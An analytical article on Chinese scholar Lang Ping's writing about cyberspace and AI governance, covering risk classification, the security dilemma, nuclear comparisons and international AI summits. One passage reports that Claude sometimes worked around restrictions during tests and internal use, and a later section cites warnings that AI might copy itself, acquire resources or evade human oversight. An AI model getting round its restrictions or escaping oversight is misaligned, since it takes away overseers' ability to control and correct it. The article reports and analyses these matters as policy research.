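# Lang Ping on the global governance of artificial intelligence

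## Who Lang Ping is and what the work on cyberspace argued

Lang Ping (郎平) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who has written about how states make rules for cyberspace and, more recently, for artificial intelligence (AI). Lang works at the Institute of World Economics and Politics, part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body that advises the government. The volleyball player and national coach of the same name is a different person.

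Lang studies global governance, meaning the rules, forums and habits of cooperation that states and others use to handle cross-border problems without a world government. AI raises such problems because people in one country can use, copy or misuse a system that a company built in another, and no national law applies to all of them. In writings on AI, Lang treats preventing risk as the main purpose of global governance and great-power rivalry as a main obstacle to it.

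Lang appears from the bylines to be a specialist in security. In May 2024 Lang was a researcher and director of the institute's national security research office. A 2026 English byline reads "Senior Fellow and Director of Security Studies Division", which is probably the same post translated differently. A 2019 newspaper byline lists Lang as vice-director of the whole institute, which would be a much higher rank and fits badly with the later bylines. The newspaper may have left out the name of a department.

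### The writings on AI

Lang has few known writings on AI. The earliest is an interview in Chinese, published on 17 May 2024 on China Social Sciences Network, the academy's news site. Li Xiang of the site conducted the interview and wrote it up, so the sentences are loose, as in speech. It has eight paragraphs and a little over a thousand characters. It belongs to a set of five commentaries, *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance, 2024), on the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The occasion supplied the topic and some of the vocabulary, and Lang adds a way of sorting risks.

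*Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial* (Lang, 2025), a later and longer piece, surveys the progress of AI governance, the difficulties it has met and China's part in it. The essay first appeared in the English edition of *Contemporary World*, a journal of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department. Cristhiano Duarte, a professor at the Federal University of Bahia, translated it for the Brazilian journal *Princípios*, where it takes up ten pages of the September to December 2025 issue. It is written for readers interested in policy, and much of it lists summits, resolutions and declarations. Lang's own analysis is mostly in the part on difficulties and the conclusion. The part on China mostly restates official initiatives and gives no evidence for its claim that the international community has widely acclaimed China's efforts.

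The longest text is *Research Trends of Artificial Intelligence Governance by Think Tanks in the West* (2026), which Lang wrote with Zhang Mengxi, a doctoral candidate at the academy's university. It examines 911 publications from seven research institutes, six American and one Belgian, released between January 2023 and April 2026. The study is in English and takes up 29 pages of the first issue (June 2026) of a serial from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Its stated aim is to draw lessons for China. Most of its pages report what Western analysts think, and because it was co-written, its judgements cannot be attributed to Lang alone.

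### Two models for running the internet

Before writing about AI, Lang wrote about the internet, where governments had been arguing for years over who should make the rules. The domain name system is an example of what they were arguing about. Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and the system translates names that people can remember into those numbers. It relies on a single master list at the top, the root zone, which holds endings such as .com, .org and .cn. Whoever edits that list decides which endings exist and who runs each one.

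The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has coordinated the domain name system since 1998. Firms that sell domain names, engineers, user groups and academics work out its policies together, and a committee of governments advises its board. This sharing of rule-making between governments and non-state groups is called multi-stakeholder governance. Under multilateral governance, states make the decisions, usually through the United Nations. The body most often proposed for governing domain names this way has been the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which every member state has one vote.

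Supporters of the multi-stakeholder model point out that the people who run the networks know how they work, and that a government with no veto over the naming system cannot use it to silence critics abroad. Opponents reply that the participants in such meetings tend to be American companies and well-funded Western organisations, while a small country without a large internet industry at least has a vote at the UN. Both arguments have some truth in them. Harvard's Belfer Center, in *Governing Cyberspace*, ranks the divide among the most prominent ideological conflicts in the field, with China and Russia on the side of state sovereignty and most liberal democracies on the other. The divide had already split a treaty conference in Dubai in December 2012, where 89 states, including China and Russia, signed revised telecommunications rules. The United States and most of Europe refused to sign,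 partly because they feared the text would open the internet to government control.

Lang's parent academy supports sovereignty in cyberspace. In 2020 it was one of six bodies that released *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, by Wuhan University, the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* argues that the meaning of sovereignty grew with the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions, and that extending it to cyberspace continues this history. The statement carries only the names of institutions, so it is evidence of the setting in which Lang works but little evidence of Lang's own opinion.

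### The 2014 article

Lang's article on cooperation and contest in making rules for global cyberspace appeared in the sixth 2014 issue of the Chinese journal 国际展望. The year before, Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, had leaked documents on American surveillance of foreign networks, and even close US allies had begun to ask who controlled the internet.

Lang's argument starts from the claim that states feel insecure in cyberspace and that this creates a demand for rules. Presumably this is because an attacker can strike cheaply from far away and hide behind machines in third countries, so no state can make itself safe by its own defences alone. It also needs other states to agree to hold back, police their own territory and help trace attacks. But insecurity does not guarantee agreement, because it also gives governments good reason to build offensive tools of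 their own, keep them secret and doubt promises they cannot check.

In Lang's account, whether fear leads states to cooperate or compete depends on the threat. They mostly cooperate against cybercrime and terrorism, but compete over conflict between states, especially cyberwar. The difference is whom the rules restrain. A ban on bank fraud restrains fraudsters, whom hardly any government wants to protect, while a ban on attacking power stations restrains the governments that sign it, so each has to consider whether it would give up more than its rivals.

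Events since 2014 mostly support Lang's ranking, though the difference is one of degree. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, and nothing comparable exists for cyberwar. But the treaty was contested. Russia had pushed for it as an alternative to the 2001 Budapest Convention, which most Western states had joined and Russia had rejected. Human rights groups and technology companies opposed it because of the surveillance powers it gives governments. States that agree on fighting criminals can still disagree about what counts as a crime and how far one country's police powers may extend into another. Agreement on terrorism is harder still, because UN members have never settled on a general definition of it.

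Lang then divides the contest into three layers: technical, military security, and countermeasures, which are the steps states take in response to threats. Control of the root zone is an example of a technical contest. Whether the laws of war apply to a cyberattack is a question of military security. Countermeasures require a state to decide what it may do to an attacker it has identified only with some probability. In 2017 a UN group of government experts ended without a report because its members could not agree on how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations.

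This division is useful to negotiators because a dispute on one layer need not stop work on another. Engineers from rival countries, for example, have kept agreeing on technical standards through years of bad relations. But the layers overlap. A government that fears an adversary could cut its country off from the network sees the root zone as a military matter as well as a technical one.

Lang described two disputes in the politics of the time. The United States and Europe disagreed over control of the internet, and the Western countries together disagreed with China and Russia over the model of governance. The transatlantic dispute concerned the US government's special position. ICANN worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, and after Snowden's leaks the European Commission called for a more international arrangement. This dispute faded quickly. The US government announced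 in March 2014 that it would give up its role, and it let the contract lapse in October 2016. But it handed oversight to the multi-stakeholder community and expressly ruled out a transfer to governments. The Europeans could accept that, but China and Russia got little of what they had asked for and the dispute over models continued, so Lang was right to treat the two disputes separately.

Lang judged that the rules for cyberspace had by then reached only the stage of "norm emergence", a term from a theory that the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998. In their account, a norm, meaning a shared standard of proper conduct, first emerges when a few advocates try to persuade others of it. If enough states adopt it, a cascade follows in which the rest join, often for the sake of reputation. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop debating it. Lang was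 therefore saying that nobody yet had rules for cyberspace that others felt bound to follow.

A year later, in 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, one of which is that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms. These endorsements look like the start of a cascade, and by that measure Lang's judgement was out of date within about a year. As a description of how states behave, however, it has lasted far longer. In December 2015, hackers whom the American and Ukrainian governments linked to Russia cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine.

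Later Chinese scholarship is more pessimistic than a theory of steady stages would suggest. In *系统性困境与方向选择*, a study of the state and possible direction of cyberspace governance, Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) and Zhang Luyao (张璐瑶) (2023) find that the process has slowed in recent years. They blame the formation of blocs, the treatment of every issue as a security issue, and the fragmentation of rules. In their view, existing mechanisms no longer match the reality they are supposed to govern, and the gap may well widen. The word "emergence" somewhat obscures the possibility that norms can stall or go backwards.

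Lang's practical advice in 2014 was to clarify bottom lines first. The case for this is that governments waste years on general principles when they do not know what the other side will refuse under any circumstances. The September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping shows what the approach can yield. The two governments did not restrict espionage in general and promised only not to steal trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of their own companies. The promise was narrow enough for both to accept, but it was fragile, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of having broken it.

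One objection to this advice is that a government that announces its bottom line has a motive to exaggerate it, so it has something to trade away. Another is that some agreements exist only because the wording was vague enough for each side to read its own position into it. If the experts in 2015 had begun by stating what they would never accept on self-defence, the talks might have deadlocked that year instead of in 2017.

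### Later writing on cyberspace

By 2019 the emphasis had shifted from states' common needs to China's own. *Developing ICT key to securing cyberspace* (Lang, 2019) is a short opinion column for the English-language newspaper *China Daily*, written after the Chinese authorities made public three cases of cyber espionage. (ICT stands for information and communications technology.) Parts of the column restate policy, such as the six goals of the government's 2017 strategy for cooperation in cyberspace.

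Its own contribution is an assessment of where China had influence and where it did not. China connected to the internet in 1994 but, by Lang's account, began to take part in governing it only at the start of the next century. By 2019 it had achieved its main goal in bodies dealing with social policy, which was to have a greater say. Its influence was growing in the digital economy, where Lang assigns rule-making to intergovernmental organisations such as the World Trade Organization and the G20. It still had to widen its influence on cybersecurity. Its weak point was the technical side, which covers protocols, domain names and web addresses. There China had less say than its national power and number of users warranted.

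That complaint rests on the debatable idea that influence should follow power and population, which would entitle large states to more of it than small ones. Defenders of multilateral rule-making usually argue instead that states are equal. Zhang Xin, a law professor in Beijing, relies on this idea of equality in remarks on a Chinese paper about cyberspace rules, carried by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Zhang says the paper's approach would let developing countries help write rules that they have so far only received. Chinese writers can use both arguments while China has less than its share of influence, but the two will be harder to combine if it comes to have more.

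Lang's remedy in 2019 was for China to innovate, because a country needs "cyber technology and power" to increase its say and China's core technology still lagged behind that of the United States. This is a more hard-headed view of rule-making than that of the 2014 article, which attributed the demand for rules to an insecurity that all states feel. Lang's column also calls for more international collaboration and for China to provide more global public goods, meaning benefits that other countries can share. But it does not discuss how the United States or others would react to a stronger China in cyberspace, although by the 2014 article's reasoning, a rival's growing capability is one of the things that make states feel unsafe.

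## The risks Lang identifies and why security risks hinder agreement

In the 2024 interview, Lang says that the Global AI Governance Initiative exists mainly to avoid risk, and the headline extends this to global AI governance as a whole. This description is narrower than the Initiative, which also deals with aid to poorer countries and access to technology. But Lang's view of its purpose explains why most of the interview is about how to distinguish kinds of risk.

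Lang divides the risks into ethical and security risks, but says almost nothing about ethics and gives no example of an ethical risk. The interview's three concrete problems are fake news, privacy and intellectual property, and Lang classes all three as security risks. The Chinese word for security, 安全, also means safety, so it is broader than the English word. The classification still matters, because someone who sees fake news as an ethical question will ask about honesty and free speech, while a security official will ask who spread it and how to stop them.

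Lang also describes AI policy as mostly a sovereign matter for each state, yet says that global governance requires states to bring their policies together in a unified standard. Lang does not explain how states could do this while each keeps final authority over its own policy.

### How Lang sorts risks

Lang lists the security problems that AI may cause and then examines each from several angles, including motive. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of poor training data is an unintentional risk, while a gang that uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages poses a deliberate one. According to Lang, technical prevention is enough for the first but cannot solve the second. This is presumably because engineers can fix a fault permanently, whereas an opponent will look for another method. Deliberate harm therefore also calls for policing, deterrence or diplomacy.

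Lang's rule is too simple. Lang sometimes sorts risks by whether someone meant the harm and sometimes by whether human action caused it, but people can cause harm without meaning to. A company might do so by releasing a system without testing it, and the remedy may be a law on liability. Technical measures can also work against people with bad intentions. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a non-binding document that two bodies under the country's internet regulator released in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that one of the framework's measures against terrorists seeking weapons knowledge is to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of AI training. Lang's rule would be easier to defend if it said that technical means alone cannot stop deliberate harm.

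Lang also distinguishes between the objective and subjective parts of a risk. The objective part is the development of AI itself, which Lang treats as relatively fixed. The subjective part is how a state experiences it, which depends on the state's circumstances, above all its ability to defend itself. The same hazard therefore feels smaller to a state with stronger defences.

Lang also asks how important the threatened interest is, and distinguishes a country's overall, major and ordinary interests, but does not define the boundaries between them in the interview. Framework 2.0 instead grades risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and on what scale. A regulator can check most of that before anything goes wrong. Under Lang's approach, two governments could grade the same system differently, because the interest at stake depends on what each government values. The framework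 also sorts risks by origin, with separate classes for flaws in the technology, dangers in its use and wider effects on society, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that monitors Chinese standards. These classes give some idea of who should act, which Lang's categories mostly do not.

Lang concludes that a country with enough security capability can "embrace risk" instead of fearing it. This seems to conflict with the claim that governance exists to avoid risk. The two claims are consistent if Lang means that a country able to contain the damage can reasonably use a technology that would be reckless for others to use. For example, a hospital with good backups and trained staff can try out AI tools that a badly run one should avoid.

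Lang ties this conclusion to the overall national security concept, a doctrine Xi Jinping introduced in 2014 that treats political, economic, technological and other kinds of security as one whole, which the state must balance with development. Under this doctrine, giving up a useful technology also harms security, because a country that falls behind becomes weaker. But the doctrine applies to a single state. If every country accepts as much risk as its own defences allow, the best-defended countries determine how fast the technology develops, and the others have to live with technology they cannot handle.

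### Two test cases

AI systems that act on their own, usually called agents, do not fit easily into Lang's division of risks by motive. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from the American company Anthropic, reports that the company's AI model Claude sometimes worked around restrictions during tests and internal use, with minimal effects in the real world. No human meant harm, so in Lang's scheme this is an unintentional risk and technical prevention should suffice. But an agent that finds a way past a barrier behaves more like an opponent than a faulty machine, and fixing one gap may not stop it from finding another. Better engineering may still solve most of the problem, but somebody also has to decide how much freedom to give an agent and who must report failures.

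*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has finer categories, which help a little. Its 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk and, separately, whether the outcome is intentional, defined as an expected result of pursuing a goal. It can therefore classify harm that an AI system causes in pursuit of a goal, which Lang's scheme cannot. Of the risks that could be classified, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, and the source documents left the rest unclear. These figures measure how often writers mention a risk, not how likely it is. Slattery and colleagues also concede that many risks arise from people and AI systems acting together, so assigning them to one or the other is a simplification. This applies to the agent, since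 people set the task and the system chose how to carry it out.

The division between objective and subjective risk works less well in a different case. Suppose an attacker uses AI to find a flaw in software that hospitals and power companies use worldwide. A country with many skilled engineers installs the fix within days, while one with few leaves its machines exposed for months. In Lang's terms, the two countries face the same objective risk but different subjective risks. AI probably widens the gap between them because it shortens the time available for repairs. Lang and Zhang cite an American commentary from April 2026 which argued that AI mainly makes cyber threats more efficient rather than more innovative.

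"Subjective" is a misleading word for this difference. Lang says that a capable state does not feel the risk to be a challenge, but attributes this to the state's security capability, which is a matter of fact. The weaker country in the example is right to worry. Researchers who study natural disasters avoid the confusion by separating a hazard, such as an earthquake, from vulnerability, such as badly built houses. Both are objective, whereas perception can err in either direction, since a strong state may overrate its defences and a weak one may not know that the flaw exists. The remedies also differ, because better information corrects a false perception but a vulnerable country needs engineers and money.

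Other Chinese scholars have examined the politics of perceived risk more closely. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* (Beyond dualism), sorts AI risks by how high they are and how easily people can identify them. Qi argues that actors who judge the level of risk differently also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take. Combined with Lang's point about strong defences, this suggests that the states best able to write and enforce rules may feel the least need for them. Dong Ting (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that states and companies promote the accounts of AI risk that suit their interests, though Dong regards this contest as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology. If Dong is right, a government's stated fears are weak evidence of how vulnerable it is.

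### The nuclear comparison and the security dilemma

By 2025 Lang had moved from classifying security risks to explaining how they hinder agreement. In the 2025 essay, Lang treats disinformation and automated cyberattacks as a common challenge for all countries. Military uses differ because they change how states fight each other and add uncertainty to an already tense world. Lang calls the war in Ukraine a laboratory for AI, with uses in drones, intelligence, decision support, cyber operations and "cognitive warfare", meaning efforts to shape what an enemy's people and leaders believe. This contrast resembles the one in the 2014 article between states' cooperation against criminals and their competition over cyberwar.

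Lang starts from the premise that AI is easy to use and can spread quickly. This is true of finished software, since anyone with suitable computers can copy a published model. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and factories that satellites and inspectors can find. But building the most capable AI models takes huge data centres and a lot of money, so governments may have more control over the production of AI than over its use.

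Lang infers from this premise that AI may threaten national security even more than nuclear weapons do. The reasoning has a gap, because ease of use and rapid spread increase the number of people who could do harm but do not show how much harm each could do. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and Lang describes no use of AI that would have comparable results. The examples from Ukraine show only that AI helps armies fight.

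A better case for the comparison would rest on how AI could add to the danger from other weapons. Lang and Zhang report a warning from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that AI could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction. They also report Stanford research which found that AI agents in charge of high-stakes military decisions can escalate a conflict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. If that happened, AI would be dangerous partly because nuclear weapons exist, and it would matter less which is the greater threat.

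The comparison also affects which controls look sensible. Lang and Zhang describe a dispute about this without taking a side. Michael Vermeer of RAND proposed in 2024 that governments could follow the nuclear model, with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, if AI turns out to need large resources and to threaten widespread harm. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn replied in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework, partly because it raises expectations that governments can stop models from spreading. Lang also says that AI spreads easily, and if so, the controls that have limited nuclear weapons will probably work less well on it.

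Lang then argues that governments often put national competitiveness and deterrence first. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. A state that builds up its deterrent may not want to attack anyone, but its rivals cannot be sure of that, so they arm too and all end up less safe. This is called the security dilemma. Lang advises policymakers to seek advantages without creating such a dilemma, but does not say how.

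AI makes that harder because it has both civilian and military uses, as Lang notes in the essay's conclusion. Inspectors can count missiles, but software that sorts satellite images for farmers may look much like software that picks targets.

Finally, Lang concludes that prioritising deterrence will make states much less willing to govern AI together. The history of nuclear weapons counts against this conclusion. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The next year they set up a direct line between their governments and, together with Britain, signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences and long-range missiles. They kept their deterrents throughout, and accepted limits partly because they feared that deterrence might fail. In November 2024 Joe Biden and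 Xi Jinping set a small precedent involving AI when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Lang could reply that the agreements of the 1960s followed a near-disaster, and that each side could check the 1972 limits by satellite. The understanding between Biden and Xi includes no way to check compliance. Lang's conclusion therefore accurately describes what usually happens, but danger can also push rivals towards rules, especially when they have just come close to disaster and can verify what the other side does.

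### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions, are a more direct test. Xu Peixi recounts them in *The Dual Tracks of International AI Governance Debates under the UN Framework*, an article in the same Fudan volume as Lang's study with Zhang. In 2013, states put the subject on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. After three years of informal meetings, they set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019, the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain accountable for using them. It did not agree on what to ban, whether to write a treaty, or how to enforce one.

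The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted a binding treaty. The United States opposed a preventive ban and argued that smart weapons can reduce harm to civilians. Russia wanted a flexible definition and did not want to rush to agree on one. China proposed in 2022 to prohibit only "unacceptable" weapons, which would have to be lethal, autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so this ban would do little to restrict its signatories.

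Xu sees the main conflict as one between military powers that want to keep their future advantages and weaker states that want early restrictions. This partly supports Lang, because competition over security has kept the strongest states from accepting binding limits. But those states have continued to negotiate, usually in two sessions a year, and have accepted principles that do not restrict their arsenals. Xu still thinks a treaty is possible, because even great powers need rules to avoid major risks and miscalculation, but believes much depends on the political will of the United States, Russia and China and on whether a catastrophe happens first.

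The talks also show that insecurity affects states differently. Weaker states cannot win an arms race, so the danger makes them more eager for rules. Lang remarked in 2024 that a hazard poses a greater threat to a poorly defended country. This would have helped to explain the difference, but Lang does not use it in the 2025 essay and discusses states in general.

### Artificial general intelligence and loss of control

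Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people at most intellectual work. In 2025, Lang describes it as something that may let machines think and act like humans. Lang briefly acknowledges that the threats from future AGI could strongly motivate states to reach a consensus, but says national security is the priority for now. Lang does not specify those threats in the essay. In the 2024 interview, Lang names humanity's overall survival as one of the Initiative's two concerns but does not return to it.

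Researchers worry most often about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that people did not give it and they can no longer stop it. Chinese policy documents discuss this threat more than Lang does. The Initiative called in 2023 for AI to remain under human control. Framework 2.0, published after Lang wrote the essay, goes much further. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, quotes its warning that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. The remedies Sheehan and Singer list include circuit breakers for extreme situations, but they add that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so.

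The 2026 study discusses the subject at greater length, mostly by reporting what others think. Lang and Zhang cite analysts who take the risk of human extinction seriously and others who fear that talk of catastrophe leads to bad policy. They also cite a RAND assessment that could not rule out extinction but found that the threats would develop slowly, which might give people time to respond. In their conclusion, they expect China and the West to keep up a limited dialogue on catastrophic risks and nuclear stability, partly to "prevent loss of control". They do not define the phrase, but they mention miscalculation next to it, so they may mean losing control of a crisis as much as losing control of a machine.

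Lang could have discussed loss of control more fully, because rivals might have reason to prevent it together. A ban on building systems that nobody can control would restrain the governments that signed it, as a ban on cyberwar would, but it would also protect each of them from its own mistakes. The security dilemma would remain, since a government that trusted its own engineers and feared its rival's could still decide to build such a system first.

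## Which forums make AI rules and why they do not converge

Lang opens the 2025 essay with a history of AI governance. It begins around 2010, when UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began studying how AI would affect their fields. AI formally joined the global agenda in 2017, when a report by the UN Secretary-General first listed it as a subject of global governance. Meetings and documents multiplied after the advances in generative AI in 2022, and Lang lists more than a dozen of them. The list is mostly chronological, so it does not show how much each body can do. Most of the bodies publish principles or host talks, and none on the list has placed a legal duty on a government or a company.

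### What each forum can do

UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, have done the most to set norms. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The OECD published principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024 to put more emphasis on privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. The G20, a group of large economies, issued principles in 2019 that drew on the OECD's. China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD, so it accepted much the same principles through the G20. The forums agree fairly well on general principles. Nearly all want AI to be safe and centred on people, and they leave each government to decide what that requires.

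A non-binding text can still end up in law. In 2023 the OECD's members agreed on a new definition of an AI system, which Lang calls a key reference for policy worldwide. It covers machine-based systems that infer, from the input they receive, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The ability to infer distinguishes these systems from ordinary software, which only follows rules that a programmer wrote. The European Union used nearly the same wording in its AI Act of 2024, so a company's legal duties in Europe now depend partly on the OECD's definition.

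The smaller forums have produced less. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its Hiroshima process in 2023, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. That year BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, decided to set up a study group on AI. In July 2024, members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose leading powers are China and Russia, declared that they would work together against AI risks, but neither this declaration nor the BRICS decision gives regulators much they can use.

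The UN has the widest membership. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that the UN was the "ideal place" to set global standards, and welcomed calls for a new UN body to monitor and govern AI. That October he announced an advisory body to draw together existing proposals. In 2024 the General Assembly passed two non-binding resolutions by consensus. The United States proposed the one in March, on safe and trustworthy AI. China proposed the one in July, on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. In September member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which is also non-binding and makes AI governance one of its five objectives.

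The new UN institutions are more modest than the one Guterres had in mind. A scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss it. Lang describes both using documents from March 2025, one of them an early draft. The General Assembly approved the final terms in August 2025, asking the panel for reports that inform policy but do not prescribe it and limiting both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

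Lang says little about technical standards, though they may affect companies more than any declaration does. She mentions the ITU mainly as the host of AI for Good, a yearly summit it started with the XPrize Foundation in 2017, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) only as a place where China helps to write standards. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Compliance is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract, and an auditor can then check it.

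The essay leaves out the main exception to this voluntary pattern. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature an AI treaty that binds the states that ratify it. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, but China has not signed. Lang also omits the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Military uses are central to Lang's explanation of why states fail to agree, but hardly any forum on the list deals with them.

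AI rules fail to converge partly because the forums that make them have different members. The United States belongs to the OECD and the G7 without China, and China belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation without the United States. Each can therefore draft texts with friendly countries before it has to persuade the other.

### Companies and technical experts

Lang treats companies mostly as instruments of national competition. Lang mentions the Chinese firm DeepSeek because its model alarmed Western governments, and describes the Global Dialogue as open to several sectors, but gives companies no role in making rules. Engineers and scientists get little more attention, except in the discussion of the UN panel.

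The summit documents give companies a larger role. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to those who develop the most capable systems. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish how they would handle severe risks and not to release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits they had set themselves. These promises were voluntary. But a company usually knows what its model can do months before any government does, so an account of who makes AI rules should include companies even if one thinks they have too much influence.

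### Who signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Lang writes that China took part in the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and signed the declaration at each. The claim about signing is correct for Bletchley Park and Paris but not for Seoul. The UK Government lists China among the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. China also signed the Paris statement in February 2025, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily, *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025).

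The claim is wrong for Seoul. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the three official texts. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' declaration and to an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. China attended the ministers' meeting, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent reported, but it is not listed among the parties to any of the three texts.

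The mistake may come from an official line that Lang seems to have repeated without checking. Lang says that China signed with a "highly responsible attitude", the same phrase that China's envoy to the Paris summit, Zhang Guoqing, had used about China's record in AI governance (Beijing Review, 2025). Lang also calls it regrettable that the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris, but does not mention China's absence in Seoul.

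The error matters because the Seoul summit produced some of the most specific plans of the three summits. Ministers there agreed to help identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that help make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The leaders' annex proposed a network of bodies to share tests and information about incidents. China joined neither plan, which would have been good evidence for Lang's view that the great powers are failing to agree.

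The Paris text placed fewer demands on its signatories. The EU's member states approved it as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A note at the top of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits. The signatories also praised an open, "multi-stakeholder" approach. China usually prefers to leave rule-making to states, so its signature suggests either that it is somewhat flexible or that the term commits signatories to little.

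### Is AI too young for global rules?

Lang argues that common rules are hard to reach partly because AI is at the start of its life cycle. Lang says that AI is advancing fast but is not yet widely used, and that governments keep revising their own rules, so nobody can say how far global governance should extend. Lang gives two examples from the Paris summit. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, announced that the EU had begun to loosen its AI rules to encourage innovation, and US vice-president JD Vance warned that too much regulation could destroy a young industry.

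Lang's claim about AI use was doubtful when the translation appeared. In August 2025, when *Princípios* received it, OpenAI was reporting about 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. The claim was more defensible for businesses. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that only 13.5% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, rising to 20% in 2025. By late 2026 the description was plainly out of date, because AI agents could often finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more.

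Lang foresaw that the technology might take more than one path, but worked out the consequences of only one. If progress stalls, Lang expects governance to concentrate on capacity-building, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and the security risks of existing systems. Lang gives no comparable account of what governments should do if progress continues or speeds up, which is what happened. The UN has spent much of its effort on capacity-building anyway, probably because help for poorer countries is easier to agree on than limits for rich ones.

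Lang's argument about national rules is better supported. A negotiator who wanted to copy the European model would have had trouble defining it because it was still changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In August 2026 the Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models took effect.

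But Virkkunen and Vance offer little support for the argument from immaturity. Their concern was competition, since both wanted their own economies to gain from AI, and neither complained that it was too new to understand. Both were also moving toward lighter rules. Governments that all prefer light rules might find it easier to agree on some, though those rules would probably be weak.

A technology's newness can also be a reason to make rules early. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. One response is to start early with rules that are easy to revise. Some rules also work without a forecast of what AI will be able to do in five years, such as a promise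 between two governments to warn each other about serious accidents.

### Rivalry and the retreat from common rules

Lang's other explanation is that AI has become a source of national power. Lang argues that as more countries join the race, their conflicting views of the technology deepen international divisions and make unified global rules harder to reach. The evidence is a series of announcements from early 2025. Donald Trump presented the Stargate project, with a promised $500 billion over four years, to secure the American lead. Ursula von der Leyen responded with InvestAI, a European Commission investment plan. DeepSeek's model, which some American commentators called a "Sputnik moment", showed that China could compete at the forefront of AI.

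These announcements show that there is a race, but they are weaker evidence that countries cannot agree on rules. Countries that compete to sell airliners still accept common safety standards. Lang also writes as if Stargate were a government investment, but most of the money was to come from companies such as SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. This matters because the American government then has companies' business plans to protect as well as its own power.

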